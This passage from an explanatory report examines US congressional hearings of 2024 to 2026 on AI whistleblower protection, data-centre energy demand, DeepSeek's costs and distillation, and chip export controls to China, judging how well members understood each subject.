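Harris argued more broadly that voluntary commitments do not work. In July 2026, after a series of AI incidents, Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) likewise argued that a new industry security alliance was no substitute for rules.

### Whistleblower protection

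Blumenthal asked the witnesses why employees found it hard to speak out. Saunders said that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose their shares. One person who had refused was Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, who testified to the Senate in September 2026. After the news site Vox reported on the terms, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would release former employees from them.

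Toner pointed out that whistleblower protections usually cover people who report illegal conduct, but few laws governed AI development, so an employee could report a serious danger and have no protection. Right after her answer, Blumenthal restated the problem correctly, observing that failing to build safety features might be unethical and harmful without being illegal.

Saunders wanted protection for employees who report risks to society, and a government contact who would understand them. Mitchell said employees also needed advice before they spoke, because they could lose their jobs and be unable to afford a lawyer. In her written testimony, she called existing protections "virtually meaningless", because a company could easily fire someone and claim another reason.

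In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn among its sponsors. The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. California passed a narrower law that September. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed that someone could steal a model might not be protected. Congress had not passed Grassley's bill by August 2026, when the website that published *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) was asking readers to sign a petition for it.

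## The May 2025 Senate hearing on computing power, energy and chips

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after he first testified to Congress, Sam Altman appeared before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". The other witnesses were Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI; and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists 22 senators as present. All of them spoke during the hearing, which lasted three hours and eleven minutes.

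In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, Goldman (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The hearing was about what the United States had to build to stay ahead of China, whereas earlier hearings had mostly been about what AI might do to people.

### From the chip to the power station

AI companies train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. AMD and its larger rival Nvidia design them, but other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, manufacture them. Packaging plants, mostly in Asia, then join the chips to memory and to each other.

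The finished chips go into data centres. Intrator wrote that a single group of 32,000 GPUs can need about 600 miles of fibre-optic cable and 80,000 connections, and that a failure in one part can slow or stop the whole job. A data centre also needs cooling, a power supply, transmission lines, a connection to the local grid and permits for much of the construction. The slowest of these to arrange determines when it can open.

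Training a large model can use tens of thousands of chips for months. The chips exchange data constantly, so companies usually put them close together, which concentrates the demand for power in one place. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer. Companies can spread this work over many sites, but the total computing needed grows with the number of users and the length of the models' reasoning.

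Altman's written testimony gave a rough rule for why the industry keeps wanting more of everything:

intelligence ≈ log(resources used to train and run the model)

Under this rule, going from 10 units of resources to 100 brings the same improvement as going from 100 to 1,000, but the second step takes ten times as many additional units. Intrator wrote that the compute used to train leading models had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years, or roughly fivefold a year. Altman also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every year. Future demand for electricity depends on whether use grows faster than efficiency improves, but no senator asked Altman about that.

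Smith supplied a good figure for estimating what one large site uses. He said Microsoft's new data centre in southeastern Wisconsin would need roughly 400 megawatts, making the company the state's largest industrial user of electricity. If the site ran at full power all year:

400 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 million megawatt-hours

At full power, the Wisconsin site would use as much electricity in a year as about 330,000 average American homes, which each use about 10.5 megawatt-hours. If it averaged 80% of full power, it would use as much as about 270,000 homes. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave's 32 data centres were running more than 250,000 GPUs on about 360 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. The Wisconsin site would draw more power than all of those data centres combined.

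### Who followed the electricity

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member, said data centres could soon account for up to 12% of electricity demand. Her figure accurately reflected the top of the range in a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which put their share at 4.4% in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

Bernie Moreno of Ohio did worse with numbers. He complained that 90% of the previous year's new power generation had been wind and solar, which he called unaffordable and unreliable. The figure was about right for new generating capacity, the most that the new equipment could produce. Actual output is lower because sun and wind vary. A solar farm typically averages about a quarter of its maximum, so matching the Wisconsin site's annual use would take about 1,600 megawatts of panels, plus storage or other plants for the night. Moreno had a fair point about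 reliability, but he also said that Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia had a thousand years' worth of natural gas. The federal Energy Information Administration estimated that the whole country's recoverable gas would last about 86 years at recent rates of production.

Smith told Moreno that the technology industry would account for only 15% of the additional electricity the country needed. He did not say over what period, and Moreno did not ask. The Berkeley report's figures imply that data centres could account for between just under a fifth and almost half of the growth in demand from 2023 to 2028.

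John Curtis of Utah and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked who would pay for the power data centres need. Curtis wanted a "firewall" between data centres and household bills. Altman's solution was to generate much more power, while Smith said Microsoft had proposed paying a higher rate in Wisconsin to cover grid improvements. Fetterman cited a report that data centres might raise residential bills by as much as 20%, and said the higher rates could outlast the construction jobs. He asked Smith to promise that Microsoft's deal to buy power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would not raise bills in Pennsylvania. Smith said Microsoft would add as much electricity to the grid as it used and avoid raising local prices.

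Both senators understood the trade-off, but neither asked whether the new supply would arrive at the same time and place as the new demand. Microsoft later said in written answers that the plant would return to service by 2028.

Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked whether the government should study AI's environmental effects. Altman began to describe a 10-gigawatt facility that OpenAI had proposed or was building, but Markey cut him off to repeat the question. The figure was one of the most relevant of the day, because a 10-gigawatt facility at full power would use about 88 million megawatt-hours a year, half as much as all American data centres used in 2023.

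His written questions were better. He asked OpenAI how much energy it had used to train GPT-4.1, and the company replied with two paragraphs about efficiency and no figure. Microsoft told him it could not yet separate AI's energy use from that of its other cloud services. Markey had raised this lack of data as a problem.

Ted Budd of North Carolina got the most useful answer on permits by asking Smith what federal policy should focus on. Smith said state and local permits usually took six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers often took 18 to 24. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked Intrator to be as specific as possible about the same problem, but he called permitting "excruciating" and offered to give her the details privately. Lummis also raised the practical difficulty that a data centre designed to run on natural gas may still be operating after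 the president who favours gas has left office.

Congress returned to the subject at later hearings. Rev's *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy*, a transcript of a September 2025 subcommittee session, includes another call for permitting reform so that a lack of energy does not make America lose the AI race. In February 2026 the House Science Committee held a hearing on permits for data centres. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America’s AI Future*, Babin warned that authoritarian systems could shape AI if America failed to lead.

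### Chips and the AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without a cap, while China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred. About 120 countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, each faced a basic cap of around 50,000 advanced GPUs in total from 2025 to 2027, although governments and companies that met American security conditions could get more.

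At CoreWeave's rate of about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 50,000 chips need about 72 megawatts, less than a fifth of the power for the Wisconsin site. The cap would have allowed a country a substantial data centre, but not one of the largest. No senator mentioned the cap's size.

The Trump administration said the day before the hearing that it would rescind the rule, and it did so on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In his opening statement, Cruz said the rule would have "handed over key markets to China". He gave no evidence that China could make enough chips to supply those markets.

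His questions near the end were more careful. He said that scrapping the rule didn't necessarily mean having no restrictions. He described Nvidia's case for selling American chips everywhere and the case for holding back the most advanced ones, then asked each witness what should replace the rule. All four accepted some limits. Altman wanted OpenAI to keep its biggest data centres and its training in the United States, and to build inference centres with partners abroad. Smith wanted to remove the caps but keep the security standards, including checks that the Chinese military could not use the chips remotely from another country.

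Cantwell had joined Cruz in urging the Biden administration not to adopt the rule. She wanted buyers to show that chips would not reach China and to let American cloud companies into their markets. She also proposed a "tech NATO" of five advanced democracies. Intrator pointed out that other countries would still want AI and would buy whatever they could get. Cantwell understood that export policy must cover both security and sales, but she did not explain how anyone would check a buyer's assurances. Later hearings on smuggling took up that problem.

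The official record quotes Cantwell as hoping that "our OpenAI standard wins the day", which sounds as if she were promoting one of the witnesses' companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* prints the phrase as "open AI standard", which fits her argument for open systems. The official record also gives the name of OpenAI's o3 model as "2003", so quotations from it need checking.

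Andy Kim of New Jersey tested the main commercial argument for exports. The witnesses wanted the world to use the whole American "stack", from chips to applications. Kim followed up by asking whether a country that built on American infrastructure would then be likely to choose American applications. Altman said it would probably be only "marginally more likely" to do so, a much weaker claim than the speeches about the stack had suggested.

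Eric Schmitt of Missouri estimated that China was perhaps two to six months behind on language models and a couple of years behind on chips. He asked whether designing chips and models together would increase America's advantage or help China catch up. This was also a good question because it distinguished the lead in models from the lead in chips, which other senators had treated as one. Instead of addressing it, Altman talked about winning with popular products, and Schmitt moved on to censorship in Europe.

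Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked Su in writing about the assembly, testing and packaging of chips in Southeast Asia. Su replied that most high-end packaging capacity was in Asia and that this was a growing risk, which a new American chip factory would not remove.

### Cruz, Altman and approval before release

Cruz wanted Congress to copy the light regulation of the early internet. He said "standards" was often a code word for regulation. He then asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

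In 2023 Altman had proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process, which few executives would defend, but Altman rejected approval before release in general. He also told Cantwell that America did not need NIST to set AI standards, though it could help. The other three witnesses said the country did need NIST to set them.

Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". He said people wanted products they could trust and did not expect to test an aeroplane themselves before boarding. Schatz called the example excellent. Neither mentioned that regulators must approve an airliner before it carries passengers. Smith, who had made the aircraft comparison in 2023, now warned against preapproval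 requirements, including in the states, although he later said the federal government should lead on "pre-release reviews".

No senator reminded Altman of his licensing proposal or asked whether a licence for only the most powerful models would be disastrous too. Schatz came closest, with a written question about whether OpenAI still kept the voluntary safety commitments it had made to the Biden White House. The company answered that it continued to prioritise safe development, but did not clearly confirm that it still kept the commitments.

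Cruz misdescribed California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. He said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have set up a registration office like the one for cars. The legislature passed it by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The final version would have required safety plans and outside audits, but not the state's permission to release a model. Cruz also misread the EU's AI Act, which does not require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Schatz repeated that mistake when he said nobody on the committee wanted "European style preapproval".

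Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, or some other way for federal law to override state laws. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one light federal approach. The House passed a ten-year moratorium later that month. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

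### How much time safety got

The table lists the live exchanges and remarks about severe dangers, safety rules and model testing. It leaves out deepfakes, children, discrimination and jobs, which senators also raised. The transcript has no time stamps, so the times are estimates based on a speaking rate of 150 words a minute.

| Subject | Who raised it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| A joke about *Terminator*, and the fear that a non-state actor could win the race | Sheehy | 30 seconds |
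| Whether AI leads to "heaven or hell", and rules for the riskiest uses | Klobuchar | 1 minute |
| Whether self-regulation is enough | Schatz | 1½ minutes |
| Testing before release | Hickenlooper | 3½ minutes |
| Technology taking over "the human" | Blunt Rochester | A few seconds |
| AI in cyberattacks | Moran | 3 minutes |
| A bill on federal testing of AI | Luján | 15 seconds |
| The "singularity" | Fetterman | 2 minutes |
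| Biological and nuclear weapons, as uses to forbid in export rules | Smith, answering Cruz | 15 seconds |

The total is about 12 minutes, or 6% of the hearing. Nobody said "AGI" aloud or asked how a company would keep control of a system more capable than its staff.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the most useful safety questions. He asked how Microsoft tested its Copilot assistant and whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders would help. Smith described the safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI. Hickenlooper did not ask what happened when a company bypassed the board, although Helen Toner had testified that Microsoft did so in India.

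Fetterman told Altman that some people worried about the singularity and asked him to address it. The term loosely refers to a point at which AI progress becomes too fast to predict or control. Altman said some people used it to mean AI tools helping to create later versions of themselves, and he called for humility and caution. His answer was the hearing's only reference to automated AI research. Fetterman then compared the witnesses to Edison and ended his turn.

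The biggest opportunity senators missed was to ask about a forecast in Altman's written testimony. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a 2016 hearing, also chaired by Cruz, that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. When Altman spoke, he dropped most of his prepared statement and told a story about learning to program in his attic bedroom instead. Senators had the written version, but no one asked about the forecast at the hearing or in the written questions to him.

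Roger Wicker of Mississippi asked Altman in writing whether the government should ban "superhuman persuasion" by AI. Altman replied that OpenAI designed its models not to have an agenda, but did not say whether he supported a ban.

### Whether the committee only kept to its subject

The hearing's purpose may explain the lack of safety questions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave that purpose as finding ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". Two of the four witnesses supplied computing hardware and did not develop leading models. A Judiciary subcommittee had already held six hearings on AI oversight, and senators had only five minutes each. Carvao (2025), in the opinion piece *And Now What*, wrote that political rhetoric dominated Cruz's comments but still saw growing maturity in the debate.

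The other reading is that senators treated AI capability only as something to win. Cruz, Cantwell and most of their colleagues assumed that faster progress was good if it happened in America. Gary Peters of Michigan was an important exception. He said Altman had told him privately that AI could eliminate 70% of jobs or more, and asked how the industry would deal with the disruption. Altman did not dispute the figure. He said the change could come unusually fast, and that giving people AI tools early would help them adapt.

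The committee's remit explains why chips and power came first, but not the silence about AGI. Senators spent much of the day on electricity and wetlands permits, which are mainly the business of other Senate committees. The government's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, was part of NIST, which the Commerce Committee oversees. AGI was also directly relevant to the hearing because it was the stated aim of OpenAI, which was planning a $500 billion building programme. Senators could have asked what the new data centres were for and what would happen if OpenAI met its deadline.

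The House Energy and Commerce Committee had discussed many of the same issues on 9 April 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt told members that data centres would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. He also warned that if China reached superintelligence first, the balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict. He presented superintelligence mainly as a reason to build faster, but he also told members what he thought the electricity was for.

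## Questions about DeepSeek, distillation and chip exports to China, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning. The release surprised the American AI industry, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Less than three months after the release, Eric Schmidt warned House members that China might reach superintelligence first.

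By the end of 2026, at least seven congressional committees had asked about DeepSeek or how Chinese companies obtain American chips. Members had almost two years to learn one technical subject, and their questions show which parts they picked up.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Many people concluded from R1 that a leading model could cost less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model of December 2024 on which it built R1:

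2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. The quoted figure covered V3's final training run, which would take 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 57 days. It left out earlier research and experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the quoted figure. DeepSeek later put the additional computing for R1 at $294,000, but R1 was built on V3.

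It was therefore misleading to compare $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which they use for years to train many models and serve millions of users. But DeepSeek had also found real savings. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

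Using every parameter for every token would have taken about 18 times as many.

Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with American export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that the first Trump administration mostly restricted particular buyers, such as Huawei, by adding them to a blacklist called the Entity List. In October 2022 the Biden administration also restricted the chips themselves, for any buyer in China. The new limits covered only chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. The government did not close this gap until a year later, so DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally in 2023 and trained V3 on them in 2024.

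### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a stronger model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. The student's developer writes a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. After discarding the bad answers, the developer trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time. For each answer, the training software tries to reduce this quantity:

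loss = −Σ log(probability the student gives to each token in the teacher's answer)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at 50%. The developer then tests the student on new questions and can use the teacher to generate more examples where the student does badly.

Distillation trains a student model to answer like a teacher model without copying the teacher's weights. The student's developer still needs chips, engineers and a model to start from. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It was less clear whether DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this, which would have breached its terms of service. However, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have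 copied it.

Members often discussed distillation together with other ways for a Chinese company to catch up, which need different countermeasures:

| Route | What the company gets | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A model's answers | Detecting and blocking accounts that ask huge numbers of systematic questions |
| Theft of weights | The model itself | Computer security and staff vetting |
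| Smuggling | Banned chips, in China | Customs checks, inspections and location tracking |
| Intermediaries | Chips that another company bought under its own name | Checks on who owns the buyer and where the chips end up |
| Remote access | Time on chips in another country | Rules for the companies that rent out computing power |

### Lutnick's confirmation hearing

Nine days after R1's release, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, whose department would enforce the chip rules. Four Republican senators raised the new Chinese model with him, according to Rev's rush transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*.

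Lutnick told Ted Budd of North Carolina, "They stole things, they broke in, they've taken our IP," but offered no evidence of a break-in. Budd went on to his next question. Lutnick had earlier told Deb Fischer of Nebraska that DeepSeek relied on Meta's open platform and on Nvidia chips, which it had bought "tons of". But Meta published its models for others to use, and buying Nvidia's H800s had been legal until October 2023. John Curtis of Utah replied "Right" when Lutnick told him it was easy to be cheaper "if you steal it".

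Eric Schmitt of Missouri understood the subject better. He said DeepSeek might have used "something called distillation", which he described as asking an American system a million questions and essentially copying it. His description was roughly correct, and he said three times that DeepSeek's use of distillation was only a possibility. He did not ask how the Commerce Department could prevent it.

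Budd was also careful about the cost, saying DeepSeek had "allegedly" trained its model on export-compliant chips for a fraction of what American companies spent. He concluded only that China might not be as far behind as people had assumed. Lutnick went much further, concluding that export controls were a game of "whack-a-mole" unless tariffs backed them up.

### The House hearings of April and May 2025

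A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April. Its chair, Jay Obernolte of California, asked about a national research computing programme and state AI laws, according to a member-by-member summary in the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025). Stevens (2025), the ranking member, correctly said that DeepSeek's R1 was on a par with some of the most advanced American systems.

Brian Babin of Texas asked what the model had cost to develop and where DeepSeek got its chips. He was right to ask both, because the cost means little unless you know what hardware the company already had. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replied that DeepSeek had obtained American chips while the export controls were too weak.

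Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah asked how the risks of DeepSeek's app differed from those of its model. Allen said the app was the greater risk. It sends users' data to China, whereas an American company can download the model and run it on its own computers. Kennedy had grasped a distinction that Curtis missed when he called DeepSeek "TikTok on steroids" in January.

Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the witnesses also warned members not to dismiss Chinese progress as imitation. A month later, Darrell Issa of California did roughly that when he opened a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on trade secrets, saying that DeepSeek "contains models that clearly were taken from OpenAI", according to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). Issa mistook distillation for theft of the models themselves. Nobody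 had produced evidence that DeepSeek possessed OpenAI's weights.

Deborah Ross of North Carolina asked more openly whether DeepSeek's advances came from innovation, replication or theft. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS answered, "It's straight-up stealing," but then called the method "at minimum a legal gray area". Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, asked to comment and explained that distillation was common among American developers, that it seemed to be a small part of DeepSeek's process, and that the company's engineers were "genuinely innovating". She agreed that the legal status of distillation was unclear.

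Ross had asked a good question and received a good correction, but her next question did not take the correction into account. She asked Jensen which signs would show that China was relying on foreign knowledge, and suggested patent citations, the movement of staff from American laboratories, and similarities in code. These could help reveal stolen trade secrets, but none would detect distillation, which leaves traces in a model's answers and in the account records of the company whose model was distilled.

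Some other claims from the January, April and May hearings are easier to sort:

| Claim | Member | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| America and China are in a "dead heat" on AI | Fischer | Unsupported. OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model than o1, in December 2024 |
| DeepSeek is "TikTok on steroids" | Curtis | Confused. The comparison suits the app but not a copy of the model running in America |
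| DeepSeek's release may have been a bet against American shares | Budd | Unsupported. The link to a hedge fund was real, but he had no evidence of such a trade |
| Some people argue that DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of service | Hank Johnson | Correct, and he presented it as an allegation |
| Restricting China's access to chip technology requires other countries' help | Zoe Lofgren | Correct. Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking machines |

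### Whether the controls worked

Senators Warren and Hawley, who rarely agree, wrote in a letter after Lutnick's hearing that it was "beyond dispute" that "DeepSeek is an export control failure". They correctly blamed the Commerce Department for taking too long to close the gap that let the H800 through. But their conclusion was too confident, because DeepSeek's purchases before the ban show that the government acted late, not that a ban cannot work.

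Supporters of the controls ask how far China would have got without them. CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI* reported that Allen put this question to the House Science subcommittee. He argued that the rules had probably stopped Chinese companies from overtaking American ones, even though the Biden administration signalled restrictions in advance and gave the Chinese companies time to stockpile. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that even the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as Western ones to get the same results. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) reported that Toner told the Judiciary subcommittee the controls showed signs of being "a huge success" despite imperfect enforcement.

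Production figures support this view. On 12 June 2025, members of a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee told Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that they were worried about China gaining ground. He replied that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). A year later, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, gave the Senate an estimate that adjusts for quality. American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei:

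6.89 million ÷ 160,000 ≈ 43

6.89 million ÷ 62,000 ≈ 111

The Institute for Progress, a research group, estimated that America would thus produce 43 to 111 times as much computing power. The group's technology policy director had urged Congress to keep using the controls as leverage over China.

The best argument against the controls is that they delay China but their drawbacks grow over time. They gave DeepSeek a reason to get more out of each chip, and they give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Kessler himself warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. At a House Foreign Affairs hearing that November, witnesses said China was expanding its chip manufacturing while weak enforcement, staff shortages at BIS and gaps in allied countries' rules undermined the American controls, according to Medill on the Hill (2025). Chip controls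 also do little to stop distillation, which lets a company with fewer chips benefit from another company's expensive training.

DeepSeek's efficient training does not prove that the controls failed, however. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips could use them too and keep its advantage. Weak enforcement is a stronger objection. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited a report in December 2025 that DeepSeek now had to train its models on smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, the controls hurt DeepSeek enough to make smuggling worthwhile but were not strict enough to prevent it. Overall, the evidence suggests that the controls slowed China down, but that late rules and weak enforcement reduced the benefit.

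BIS was small for this job. The administration requested $303 million for the bureau for the 2026 financial year, and Axios (2025) reported that the money would help pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents. In July 2026 Kessler returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for another $215 million. In his prepared statement (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), he claimed that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". But according to Legis1, he called its enforcement unit overburdened during the hearing.

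He was also the first official to confirm that Nvidia's powerful H200 chips had begun shipping to China. The Trump administration, which had scrapped the AI diffusion rule in 2025, was approving these sales case by case. Members therefore had to consider legal sales as well as illegal ones.

At one of Kessler's appearances before House members, Young Kim of California said Chinese firms also get chips by setting up front companies and hiring manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them (TaiwanPlus, *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*). She cited a TSMC-made chip found in Huawei hardware in 2024. She understood the method well and asked whether BIS was properly enforcing the rules it had tightened after that discovery.

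### Distillation in 2026

By 2026 members could describe distillation more accurately, but they still tended to call it theft. In March, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a statement from one of its hearings in which the speaker correctly said that DeepSeek appeared to have trained its model on the outputs of American systems. The speaker then called this "illicitly reverse-engineering" those systems' capabilities, although its legality was unsettled.

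The House select committee called its hearing of 16 April "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Ro Khanna of California, the ranking member, pressed witnesses on the implications of distillation, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026). The committee examined distillation as part of a two-track effort to obtain advanced AI despite export controls. This was an improvement on Lutnick's hearing, where stolen software, purchased chips and copied answers had not been distinguished.

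Whether to call distillation theft is partly a matter of values. If a company breaches a contract by using false accounts to collect millions of answers from a chatbot, many people would call it stealing. But the word "theft" causes trouble when it leads members to the wrong remedy, such as better protection for model weights, which would not stop a customer from saving the chatbot's answers.

### The Senate Banking hearing of 11 June 2026

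The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls as well as banks, and its June hearing covered both. Its chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, asked, "how do we get artificial intelligence right?" Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the ranking member, spent most of her opening statement on electricity bills, company debts, jobs and Nvidia's links to President Trump. She had invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who declined.

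The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) gives Senator Warren's exchanges in full. She cited prosecutors' allegations that smugglers had diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips and servers to China, then asked David Feith how worried senators should be. "Very worried," he said, citing military uses, domestic repression and the help that American chips would give Chinese cloud companies competing abroad. Warren summarised this as "bad, bad, bad" and moved on to legislation.

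She was well informed, and her short descriptions distinguished bans on selling chips, controls on the machines that make them and ways to track smuggled chips. But she was using Feith to support bills she had already sponsored, and he raised a point about cloud competition that deserved a follow-up. If the aim is to keep Chinese cloud companies out of other countries, Congress also has to decide whether American cloud companies may rent chips to Chinese customers in those countries.

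Other senators promoted the same bills. Several Republicans argued that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). The argument is serious, and it is stronger for older chips that Huawei can nearly match than for the best chips.

### Jensen Huang's testimony on 3 December 2026

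Huang did appear in December, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Besides smuggling, Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, names as subjects Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information.

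In his opening statement, Scott gave the clearest account of the problem in any of these hearings. He said companies and individuals were using "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds to evade or outright violate" the controls. He was precise in separating evasion from violation, because a Chinese developer who rents chips in Malaysia may get around the purpose of the rules without breaking them. He then described developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

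Scott's proposed remedy was less precise. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". But remote access does not send any chips to China, and the government itself had allowed H200 exports there. Because this was a prepared statement, it is also weaker evidence of Scott's own understanding than a follow-up question would be.

Scott obtained the most important admission of the day when Huang told him that he now believed, with regret, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In June, Warren had said that Huang claimed there was no evidence of diversion. In December, Huang acknowledged it under oath but maintained that Nvidia had followed the law.

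Most of the other exchanges reporters highlighted were about Huang's conduct. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from the company. Reporters tend to favor confrontation over technical detail, so their accounts probably understate the technical questioning. Even so, the hearing seems to have focused more on whether senators could trust Huang than on how chips reach China.

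Warren objected to part of this emphasis, saying the main questions were how Huang had put profits ahead of security and why the government had let him, not "who Mr. Huang slept with." Some questions about the relationship did bear on policy. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Ruben Gallego of Arizona pointed out that spies influence their targets as well as gather information, and that Huang had been seeing the woman while lobbying Congress. The sales to Megaspeed also raised the question of how carefully Nvidia checked its customers. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) had written in January that Nvidia gave DeepSeek standard technical support because nothing public then identified DeepSeek as a military contractor.

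Members understood the hardware better than they had in January 2025. Senators had let Lutnick treat legal purchases and theft as the same thing, but Scott and Kim could later name separate routes, and Warren could match bills to some of them. Members' understanding of distillation improved less. The hearings involved different committees and mostly different people, so the improvement may reflect better material from staff rather than learning by individual members. Members with a particular interest in the subject had also been ahead from the start, as Schmitt was in January 2025.

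### The chip bills

Scott first endorsed new chip restrictions on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Warren had asked him in June to put three bills to a committee vote that month. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the final text had not come out.

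The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Warren had described it in June as a ban on exporting "advanced AI chips", but Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200s that the administration was already allowing to be exported to China. The MATCH Act, which Warren had also listed, is meant to deny China the equipment to make advanced chips itself.

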